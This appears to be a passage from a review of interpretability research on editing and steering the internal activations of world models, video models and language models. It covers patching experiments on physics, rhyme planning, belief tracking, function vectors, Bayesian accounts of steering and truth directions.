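A recurrent network stores all its information about the past in its hidden state, a fixed-size set of numbers carried from one step to the next, because it can't reread earlier frames. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, edited such a network once and compared its next 12 steps with a simulator's.

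Their network had a hidden state of 192 numbers and modelled two discs that bounce off each other and off the walls. It received the discs' positions and velocities for the first five steps and again at the moment of the edit, then nothing more. To build the edit, Liu and Chen ran the network on 1,024 pairs of cases that differed only in one component of one disc's velocity, and recorded how the hidden state differed. They summarised these differences with four directions, the columns of $U_4$, and fitted a formula that predicts the four coefficients $c$ from the current scene and the requested change in velocity:

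$$z^* = z + U_4\,c$$

The edit therefore needs no second run in which the disc really has the new velocity.

Collisions make this a good test of the update rule, because editing one disc's velocity should also change the path of the other, unedited disc after they meet. On three newly trained networks, the edited runs met all the criteria in 91%, 92% and 97% of cases where the discs had been due to collide and the edit substantially changed what followed. Without collisions, the figures were 87%, 100% and 71%, and the last was below the required rate. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks.

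The same four directions and formula also worked when Liu and Chen changed both components of a disc's velocity at once, with 90% of cases passing. They had fitted the edit only to single changes, and the network's training had included only single changes. They estimate that less than 3% of the edit's effect remained within the four directions after one step. The rest had spread through the hidden state, as expected if the network's ordinary computation was using the new velocity.

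These are some of the clearest results for a state change over several steps, but half of the network's training sequences contained a sudden change of velocity like the ones Liu and Chen later introduced by editing. Brodjian and colleagues point out that Liu and Chen's method needs such sequences to train both the model and the edit, whereas their own inverse map needs only ordinary data.

Liu and Chen also tried to edit the disc's position. The edit passed the basic comparison with the simulator in all three networks they tested, but so did a random edit and no edit at all, which shows why they needed controls. They had moved the disc by at most 0.20 units in an arena nearly ten units wide, so the original path was probably still within the allowed error.

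### Videos in which colour and speed conflict

In the experiments described so far, the edit contradicts what the model has seen. In *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse case, where a video model ignores what it has seen and an edit makes it generate the right motion.

The researchers trained a video model with 488 million parameters on a coloured mass swinging on a spring. In the training videos, red masses always swung slowly (2.2 to 3.0 radians per second) and blue ones quickly (5.2 to 6.4). In the main experiments, the model saw eight consecutive frames and had to generate the next 64. When they showed it a red mass swinging quickly, it often generated a slow one, because it had learned to predict speed from colour.

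For each such failure, they made a second run with the same motion in the matching colour, in this case a fast blue mass, which the model continued correctly. They took the difference between the two runs' activations at the observed frames and added it to the failed run after one of the 30 layers. A tracker then measured the frequency $\hat\omega$ of the mass in the finished video. The recovery score compares it with the frequencies in the two unedited runs:

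$$R = \frac{\hat\omega_{\text{edit}} - \hat\omega_{\text{failed}}}{\hat\omega_{\text{matching}} - \hat\omega_{\text{failed}}}$$

If the failed run swings at 2.6 radians per second, the matching run at 5.8 and the edited run at 5.4, recovery is 2.8/3.2, or about 0.88. Wang and colleagues count a recovery between 0.75 and 1.25 as a success.

The full difference succeeded in 92.4% of test cases across three models. When they kept only the four directions that best captured such differences, the rate was 87.8%. They could also predict the four coordinates without a matching run, from the position $x$ and velocity $v$ of the mass in the last observed frame. These give the phase of the swing:

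$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(-v/\omega,\; x), \qquad \hat z = \beta_0 + \beta_c\cos\theta + \beta_s\sin\theta$$

Here $\omega$ is the true frequency, and the coefficients differ for fast and slow targets. Edits from this formula succeeded in 85.9% of cases. In a larger comparison of 15 models, they succeeded in 81.7% of cases, compared with 58.2% for a fixed edit for each target speed, so fitting the edit to the motion of the mass helps.

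The model generates all the future frames together, starting from noise and refining them in 20 passes, and the researchers repeated the edit in every pass. A successful edit therefore changes the whole video, even though the model doesn't carry an edited state from frame to frame.

The edit also changes the colour of the mass. When it makes a slow video fast, the mass shifts towards blue, although it should stay red and only swing faster. Wang and colleagues found the same side effect with falling objects, where red went with weak gravity and blue with strong. An edit that specified the strength of gravity produced the right fall in 61 of 64 cases, but in all 64 it also shifted the colour towards the one that went with that gravity.

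This leaves some doubt about what information the edit adds. The two runs used to build it differ only in colour. If the researchers replaced the activations at the observed frames before the first layer, they would in effect be showing the model a blue mass, and it would generate fast motion as usual. In deeper layers, the difference between the runs may still represent "blue", or it may represent "fast", or the model may not represent the two separately. Building an edit from runs with the same grey mass at different speeds would help distinguish these possibilities.

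### When an edit comes too late

Wang and colleagues use "causal writability" to mean an edit's ability to change the finished video. For failures in which the motion should have been fast, the edit worked reliably up to layers 3, 6 and 6 (counting from zero) in the three models and soon stopped working after that. In models given 65 frames of motion instead of eight, it worked up to layers 16, 8 and 10.

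The edit acts on the observed frames, so it stops working once the information needed from them has passed to the future frames. Wang and colleagues traced this transfer to attention. When they restored the original keys and values of the observed frames during an edited run, the recovery disappeared. Restoring the queries of the future frames made almost no difference.

The information about the correct motion is still present after the edit stops working. In one model, Wang and colleagues amplified it in a single attention head at a later layer. At eight times the normal strength, 56% of 48 failed videos showed the correct fast motion. At sixteen times, most of the videos showed swinging at frequencies outside both training ranges. An edit that fails may therefore be too weak rather than in the wrong place, but strengthening it can push the model outside the range of motions it was trained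 on.

Writability early in training also helped predict which mistakes the model would later stop making. Among failures after 5,000 training steps, those that further training corrected had been writable at 3.8 more layers on average than those that persisted. This suggests that writability measures something about how the model weighs the two cues, beyond its response to an artificial edit.

Wang and colleagues found similar results in Wan, a pretrained video model with 1.3 billion parameters. When they trained it directly on the red and blue springs, it followed the observed motion in 9.4% of conflicting cases. When they trained it on grey springs first, it did so in 80.5%. On the same set of persistent failures, the edit stopped working between layers 12 and 13 after direct training, but worked two layers deeper when the model had trained on grey springs first.

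In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) probed the original version of the same model for whether a video was physically possible. Their probes were most accurate at layer 22, but adding noise affected the generated video's plausibility most in the early layers, especially around layers 3 to 5. They judged plausibility with another probe and had no simulator to compare against. Still, both their results and Wang and colleagues' indicate that the best layer for reading physical information from this model can be well after the layers where an edit has the most effect.

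## Patching in language models: swapped facts, planned words and characters' beliefs

Ordinary text has no simulator to compute what should follow from an edit, but an experimenter can still work out some of it. For example, a model that takes Dallas to be in California should name Sacramento as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Several groups have swapped an internal variable of this kind while leaving the text unchanged, but most then checked only one answer. The experiments on rhyme go further, because they make the edit several words before the word it should change.

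### Texas and California

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Reaching "Austin" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. To see whether the model takes both, they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to break the model's computation into millions of features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Some features responded to Dallas, some to Texas and some to the task of naming a capital.

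When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the Texas features stayed largely the same, but the model no longer named a capital.

The researchers then ran the sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. In the original Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps to other places also worked, although places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger edit. They presented these as individual demonstrations and gave no success rate.

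The answer follows from the edited fact, but a single answer doesn't show whether the edit made the model believe that Dallas is in California or only replaced one value in one calculation. Asking whether Dallas and Houston are in the same state would help to tell these apart.

In a related experiment, researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They made the same edit each time, replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English sentence, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. They could also make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, but they had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength.

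### Words planned ahead

The same researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

Researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that they gave two possible reasons for this: the transcoder missed some features, or the model does not always plan.

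The words before the rhyme changed too. After a line about boxes of books, the model with the "rabbit" edit wrote about stories that "make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". An edit that only made "rabbit" more likely as the next word would have put it at the start of the line. But the edit might just have made the whole line more rabbit-like, whether or not "hop and bounce" helped the model reach its rhyme.

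Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested whether the earlier words lead to the rhyme. They steered 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from one rhyme to another by editing activations at a single token near the end of the first line. For example, after a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

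They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. With no first line to rhyme with, the model could reach the target rhyme only if the rest of the second line led there. It did so about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. Similarly, when the model was answering a question, steering it towards an answer that began with a consonant made it more likely to write "a" than "an" before the answer.

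In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for much of the effect. Maar and colleagues copied the output of these heads from a steered run into an unsteered one, which reproduced between 59% and 93% of the change in the model's preferred next word in four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but mostly affect the output near the end of the second. The edited activations therefore stay in the cache, and the model uses them when it produces the rhyme.

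These are good examples of an edit that shapes several words coherently. But the edit changes what the model is going to write, and a plan to write "green" is not a belief that anything is green. The plan doesn't represent a state of the world that a later event could update.

### Where the rhyme is stored

Results differ on where an edit has to go. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, patched in activations from a line with a different rhyme and found a similar difference between models. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word worked in the early layers, but from about layer 30 patching the line break worked instead. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break did almost nothing at any layer, even though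 a linear probe could decode the coming rhyme there.

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Anthropic result on small open models, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. When he injected a word at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the injected word came first in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme six words later did not change. The injection thus acted as an output bias. This may be partly because Jacopin selected features by the words they promote, which favours features that act on the next word. He therefore also patched the entire activation at the line break, in every layer, and the rhyme still hardly ever changed.

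| Model | Edit at the line break | Lines with the new ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inject features for a planned word | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Patch the activation at the best layer | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B | Patch the activation at any one layer | Near 0% |
| Small open models | Patch the activation at every layer | 11 of 1,260 (4 without the patch) |

The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

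Model size seems to matter. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) measured how soon a steered line departed from the original. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, steering produced no more change than ordinary random sampling, but at 8 and 14 billion the change was larger. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model does not use the line break either.

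Whether an edit at the last word of the first line changes a plan depends partly on how "plan" is defined. That word sets the rhyme, so the edit may change how the model represents the first line's sound, and the model then rhymes with the new sound as usual. Maar and colleagues count this as planning because the edit shapes the words leading up to the rhyme. Ma and Rui describe the same models as going back to the first line's last word throughout the second line.

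### What Carla believes about the cup

A model that follows a story may have to track what the characters believe, which can differ from what is true in the story. If someone secretly replaces Carla's coffee with tea, the model should represent the cup as holding tea and Carla as believing that it holds coffee. Editing the model's representation of Carla's belief should not change its representation of what the cup holds.

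Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied simpler stories. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the answer is "coffee"; for Bob, it is "unknown".

Their experiments on Llama-3-70B-Instruct support the following account:

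1. The model tags each person, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. At the word "coffee", the model stores the tags for Carla and the cup, which serve as an address, together with the coffee's own tag.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their tags travel to the last token, where they serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the drink's tag, "second".
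4. Attention then uses that tag to retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. To test the last one, they replaced the final token's activations with those from a story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. From layer 56 onwards, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, so by then the patch carried the finished answer. In layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The patch had carried over the tag "first", and the model had looked up the first drink in the original story. An edit that pushed the model towards the other story's answer would have produced "tea".

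Prakash and colleagues could also change which drink the model assigned to which character. When the story's two sentences are reversed, the activations at "beer" carry the tags for second place and those at "coffee" carry the tags for first. They copied these activations onto the same two words in the original story, and the model answered that Carla believed the cup contained beer. This worked best in layers 33 to 38.

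Changing the tags at the people and containers had little effect by itself. The pointer and the address both come from those tags, so both changed and still matched. The answer switched only when the researchers also held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that the address kept its old tags. An edit can therefore leave the answer the same because it changed everything consistently, and a test that counts only changed answers would score this as a failure.

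In the drink swap, Carla's belief matches the real contents of the cup because she filled it, so the edit may well have changed both. To find out, the experimenter could ask what the cup really contains, then have Carla pour it into the bottle and ask about the bottle. Prakash and colleagues checked only the answer to one question about a belief.

Another of their edits comes closer to changing only a belief. Some stories include a sentence about whether Bob can see what Carla does. When the researchers patched in activations from a version in which he can, the model's answer about Bob's belief changed from "unknown" to the drink in the cup. The cup holds the same drink in both versions, so only Bob's knowledge should differ.

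In some layers, this edit also had to change both ends of a lookback. Patching the sentence about what Bob can see worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In the layers between, the edit worked only when both were patched.

### A separate input for belief

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, took a more direct approach and built a model with a separate input for beliefs. It is not a language model. It observes simulated pedestrians walking among 24 places and predicts where each one is going. From a pedestrian's earlier walks, it estimates their preferences $\hat\pi$ and their beliefs $\hat b$ about which places are open. The part that predicts the destination receives only these estimates and an encoding $z$ of the current walk:

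$$\hat p = f(\hat\pi, \hat b, z)$$

The researchers trained both estimates on the simulator's true values, so they know what each one is supposed to represent, and they can edit a belief by overwriting $\hat b$.

Marking the pedestrian's destination as closed and similar places as open halfway through a walk lowered the predicted probability of that destination by an average of 0.015 for pedestrians from the training set and 0.024 for new ones. The probability should have fallen to zero, because the simulated pedestrians never head for a place they believe is closed.

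They then gave the simulated pedestrian the same edited belief and let the simulator choose a new destination. The model's first choice matched the simulator's in 6% to 9% of cases, and the simulator's choice was among the model's top five in 35% to 37%. Random guessing would give about 4% and 21%. Edits to preferences did better, reaching 22% and 47% at best. Even a perfect model could not match the simulator every time, because the simulator chooses partly at random.

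The model seems to have learned not to rely on the belief input. When Doering and colleagues trained a version without it, accuracy at predicting destinations stayed within one percentage point of the original's. The belief estimate has the right label and training data, but it largely fails Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that the model use it.

### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

Even a belief that a model does use may not determine what it does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate the model's belief $\hat q$ about the current state $s$. From its past choices, they inferred a value $g$ for each state. The belief-action gap is the expected value the model gives up by choosing action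 $a$ instead of the best action under that belief:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Here $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. In a made-up example from the paper, moving up has an expected value of 3.95, but the model moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, a gap of 1.48.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to act immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned in writing. But the accuracy of a probe for the model's exact position fell from 35% to 13% after reasoning. The better choices therefore do not seem to come from a more accurate representation of the grid, although probe errors also affect the measured gap.

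In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined closely, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. This complicates the test for an edited belief. If a model states the edited fact and then acts against it, the edit may have failed, or the model may be making a mistake it also makes with facts it has read.

Okcu and colleagues next tried to change the model's moves by editing its activations on the last 12 tokens of its reasoning. A readout from these activations predicted how settled the model was on a move (correlation 0.77, against 0.64 for a prediction from the reasoning's length). Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random direction. Replacing the activations on all 12 tokens with those from a run that favoured another move produced the other move in 20.8% of cases at the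 best layer they tested.

Changing the text worked much better. The researchers added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move if it had given the move it would otherwise have chosen a probability below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even if that probability was 95% or more.

The 12-token edit had a weak effect, whereas in the restaurant stories a patch at the final token could change the answer every time. One likely reason is that after the edit the model could still attend to the original grid and to almost all of its original reasoning, which typically ran to about 1,500 tokens. In the restaurant stories, the patch was at the position that produces the answer, and patches in the later layers already contained the answer.

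The readout also measured how settled the model was, not which move it preferred or where it believed it was. The 20.8% therefore shows how hard it is to redirect a decision from a few tokens, but is little evidence about whether the model would act on an edited belief. The grid would suit a test of this because its rules are known. An experimenter could edit whether the model believes it has the key, then check whether it heads for the key or the door over its next several moves.

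## Steering vectors: same answer, different computation

Unlike a patch, a steering vector is usually multiplied by whatever number works best, so it can leave the model with activations that no text would produce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes steering as a causal test. If adding a direction consistently changes a behaviour, the representation behind that direction probably influences the behaviour. Shih and colleagues tested the stronger claim that a successful steering vector recreates the activation the model would have reached by itself.

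### Building a function vector

They used function vectors, a kind of steering vector that comes from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. A function vector makes a model carry out a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, when the prompt contains no instructions or examples. To build one for opposites:

1. Write prompts with ten examples ("hot" and "cold", "big" and "small") followed by a new word. Record each attention head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
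2. Shuffle the answers, so that the examples no longer show what the task is.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Repeat this for every head, over many prompts and tasks.
4. Take the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads that help most and add up their averages:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

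Here $\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on task $t$. In GPT-J, ten of the 448 heads were enough. Todd and colleagues then gave the model a word on its own and added the vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B, counting only words that the models got right when given examples.

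The same vector works for many different words, so it does not simply favour one answer. It also does more than promote a set of suitable words. Todd and colleagues built another vector that promoted the same top 100 words as the one for opposites, but it reached only 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) measured this gap between steering and decoding across more models and tasks. The gap is the reverse of the disc-world problem, where a probe could read a disc's position but the probe's direction could not move the disc.

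A function vector sets a task, which is closer to an instruction than to a fact about the world. It is also unclear whether the task would persist without repeated edits, because Todd and colleagues added the vector at every new token when the model wrote longer text.

Function vectors often need a lot of tuning. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested them on a wide range of models and 11 tasks. With the original settings, the vectors reached 90% of five-shot accuracy in only 20% of model-task pairs. Searching over the layer, the number of attention heads and the strength, with multipliers up to 64, raised this to 52%.

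### The same sign by another route

Shih and colleagues first built a function vector for the quaternion puzzle, where their register edit had changed the sign of the current state. At eight times its original size, the vector produced the next sign that the edited world required in 64.3% of new cases, compared with 80% for the register edit. But it was 2.19 times as large as the matching register edit, and only 5.7% to 13.4% of its squared length lay inside the register.

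The 64.3% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because half the moves in the puzzle reverse the sign. A vector that always forced the next sign to be the one it was meant to write would score about 50% without the model applying any move. Shih and colleagues also don't rule out that later layers convert the vector into a register edit, or that the model has a second register.

### Transplanting the natural activation

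Ordinary language tasks have no known register, so Shih and colleagues compared the function vector with the model's natural activations. They chose two cases where steering worked well: putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each test started from a prompt with shuffled examples, and the natural activations came from a matching prompt with correct examples.

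They measured how much each edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activations with the natural ones at the chosen layer and every layer after it, which produced the right answer on all 64 prompts in both models. Writing $\Delta_i(c)$ for the gain from edit $c$ on prompt $i$, and $G_i$ for the gain from this reference patch, the score is

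$$E(c) = \frac{\sum_i \Delta_i(c)}{\sum_i G_i}$$

| Edit at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activations at all later layers (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change enlarged to the vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
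| Average natural change, same size | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for a different task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural activation had almost no effect at the layer where the function vector worked. The vector was 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. It stopped working when Shih and colleagues shrank it to the natural size, so the vector did not work by recreating the model's normal activation at that layer.

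The last four rows show whether adding any vector of that size would help. In Llama, only the function vector for the task being tested helped. In Qwen, a vector for a different task helped slightly more than the vector for the past tense. Several large vectors may work in Qwen by reducing the influence of the misleading examples, but the experiment doesn't test this. Shih and colleagues looked at only one task in each model, so the difference between the models may come from the tasks.

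The natural activation might fail at this layer because Shih and colleagues added the function vectors at least five layers below the heads that make them up. At that depth, information about the task has probably not yet moved from the examples to the last token, so the natural activation there may contain little of it. This would also explain why the natural change is so small. After the patch, the higher layers can still attend to the shuffled examples, just as a model can attend again to the sentence that puts the key in drawer A. Patching just above the function-vector heads would better test whether the model has a task state at all.

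Todd and colleagues raised GPT-J's accuracy on shuffled prompts from 39.1% to 79.5% with a cruder edit, adding the model's average activation from correct prompts. But this adds a whole activation instead of the difference between two, so the edit is also much larger than a natural change.

### Taking the vector away again

If the model quickly turned the vector into its own task state, removing the vector a few layers later should make little difference. Shih and colleagues added 14 function vectors at their usual layers and subtracted each one at a later layer, leaving in place what the layers in between had computed. The task-specific effect disappeared in all 14 cases unless they subtracted the vector as late as blocks 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen, or 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. By those depths, comparison vectors also affected the answer.

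The later layers therefore seem to keep using the vector itself. But subtracting such a large vector is also a large edit. If the layers in between had already weakened the vector, the subtraction would overshoot and push the model the other way.

In another test, the prompt assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and Shih and colleagues then swapped the labels. Let $g_0$ be the vector's effect on the preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is right, and $g_1$ its effect on the same preference when label 1 is right. The effect splits into two parts:

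$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}$$

$S$ is positive if the vector pushes towards whichever label is right, while $T$ measures a push towards one label regardless of its meaning. $S$ was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, so the vectors pushed slightly against the right label. $T$ was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels in 93.3% of cases and Llama in 70.3%.

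A vector that improved the model's grasp of the right answer should have changed the labels when the prompt changed them. But these vectors came from prompts whose answer was a word, such as a Spanish translation, and the model may not use them when it chooses a label.

### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) give a very different account in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, in which steering does change what the model believes. They treat a model as inferring which concept fits its situation, such as whether to answer as a narcissist or as its usual self. Examples in the prompt are evidence for one concept or the other, while steering changes the prior, which is the probability the model assigns to a concept before any evidence.

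For a concept $c$ and its opposite $c'$, Bayes' rule in logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the prior and the second is the evidence in the prompt $x$. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-odds on the left depend linearly on the activations. Adding a steering vector with strength $m$ then shifts them by a fixed amount $am$, whatever the prompt contains. They also assume that each further example counts for a little less than the one before. With $N$ examples, the log-odds become

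$$\log o(c \mid x) = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the model's prior without steering, $\gamma$ sets the weight of the evidence, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly further examples lose weight.

Suppose $a = 2$, $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to have a 50% chance of taking on the persona, since $-6 + \sqrt{36} = 0$. It needs 16 with a steering strength of 1, and 4 with a strength of 2.

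The formula predicts that the probability of the new behaviour will follow an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, and another as the steering gets stronger. It also predicts that the two effects add in the log-odds, so an experimenter can predict how many examples will switch the model to the new behaviour at any given steering strength.

To test this, Bigelow and colleagues showed models up to 128 example answers that fitted a persona such as narcissism, then asked the models whether a statement was something they would say. In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting, and 0.97 for the tipping points. The formula has four free parameters for each model and persona. The researchers fitted it to averages over 100 sequences of examples, so it describes typical behaviour better than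 it describes any single answer.

Steering also works only up to a certain strength. Very strong steering brought the answers back to 50-50, even after many examples. In one model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

These results do not come from a simple bias towards "yes". The persona's answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector that only promoted one word would have helped on one half and hurt on the other.

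*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) reports that steering could make a model solve a problem by recalling a formula instead of listing cases, but could not create a method that was unavailable for the problem. This limit fits the account here, since a change of prior would only reweight possibilities that the model already considers.

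### Do the two accounts conflict?

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) reply directly to the Bayesian account. They prove that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering, because the set of possible prompts is countable while activations can vary continuously. Even if an experimenter chooses a vector that gives an exact match at one token, the activations differ at the next.

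The theorem covers only exact matches. A steered activation could be extremely close to a natural one and have the same effect, a possibility Mishra and colleagues leave to later work. Their experiments are more informative. They gave three small models up to 64 examples of the behaviour that steering produced. With enough examples, the models behaved more like the steered ones, but their activations moved further from the steered activations. Part of that distance may come from the longer prompt, which changes activations in many ways unrelated to the behaviour.

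The steering method also affects how far activations depart from natural ones. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), adding a straight-line direction led to output patterns far from any the model normally produces. Moving the activations along the curved surface where natural ones lie led to outputs that looked much more like normal ones.

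The two accounts mostly answer different questions. Shih and colleagues ask where a vector acts and whether later layers use it as they would use the model's own state. Bigelow and colleagues equate the model's belief in a persona with the probability that it answers as the persona would. A formula can predict that probability very well without describing how the model computes it, so both findings can be true.

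The vectors may also differ in kind. In the Bayesian experiments, a strength of 1 adds the average difference between two sets of runs, and strengths between −1 and 1 changed behaviour. Those edits seem much closer to the size of a natural change than vectors 77 or 26 times as large.

However, calling the effect a change in the "prior" implies that the computation applies the vector's contribution before weighing the examples. The formula cannot confirm this, because addition gives the same total in any order. The curves would look the same if the vector added its fixed amount to the log-odds after the model had weighed all the examples. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by steering only while the model reads the start of the prompt, then stopping and supplying the examples. If the steering had changed a lasting prior, the model should still need fewer examples than it would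 without steering.

Even then, this would be a belief about how to behave, not a belief that the key is in drawer B or that any other fact is true.

### Truth directions

Truth is closer to belief in the ordinary sense. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark averaged a model's activations over true statements and, separately, over false ones, such as sentences that put a city in the right or the wrong country. They used the difference between the two averages as a truth direction. Adding it to the activations while the model processed a false statement made the model more likely to label the statement as true, and subtracting it while the model processed a true statement had the opposite effect.

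This shows that the model uses the direction when it judges statements, but not that it takes the false statement to be true in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense. A model that had come to believe that Chicago is in Canada should also say that people there pay in Canadian dollars and reject the sentence "Chicago is not in Canada". If adding the same direction makes the model label both "Chicago is in Canada" and "Chicago is not in Canada" as true, the edit has changed its verdicts without giving it a consistent belief.

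Mishra and colleagues also warn about using steering to study truthfulness. If the edit puts a model into a state that no text would produce, its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text.

### Editing an explanation of an activation

Averages give an experimenter little control over what exactly an edit changes. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, specified the change in words instead, using a pair of trained models called a natural language autoencoder. One model turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other turns an explanation back into an activation. The experimenter edits the text, converts both versions back, and steers with the difference:

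$$\delta = \mathrm{AR}(\text{edited text}) - \mathrm{AR}(\text{original text})$$

where AR is the model that rebuilds activations.

Vitenko used this to control how often Qwen3-1.7B doubts its own work on mathematics problems. The last paragraph of each explanation predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with either a prediction that the solution goes on (the "continue" edit) or a prediction of a sentence such as "Wait, let me double-check that" (the "doubt" edit).

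Vitenko tested single edits by making one at the end of a paragraph and letting the model write 60 more tokens. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

| Edit at the end of the paragraph | Where the model had written "Wait" | Where it had gone on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 8.8% |
| Random vector of the same size | 94.1% | 6.5% |
| "Continue" | 74.2% | 6.5% |
| "Doubt" | 96.7% | 35.1% |

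Each edit pushed the model in the direction its text described, but a random vector did not. The added vector was only a quarter as long as the activation. At larger sizes, even control edits suppressed doubt.

For whole solutions, Vitenko averaged the continue edit over 35 places in one worked solution, then added this fixed direction at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, this time scaled to the full length of the activation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.82 percentage points of accuracy. On harder competition problems, it wrote 14.1% fewer tokens and lost 7 points.

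The whole-solution test measures meaning less precisely than the single edits do. The policy steers whether or not the model was about to doubt, so it removes useful checks along with useless ones. Over whole solutions, reversing the continue direction added doubt, but a fixed direction built from the doubt edit did not, even though that edit worked in the single-edit test.

Vitenko also built an ordinary steering vector from the difference between average activations before normal paragraphs and before those beginning with "Wait". In a small comparison at equal strength, this vector and the one from edited explanations each removed about 90% of the doubtful paragraphs. However, the vector from edited explanations shortened the model's reasoning by 55%, and the ordinary one shortened it by 27%. So two edits can have the same effect on one measure and still change the model's reasoning differently.

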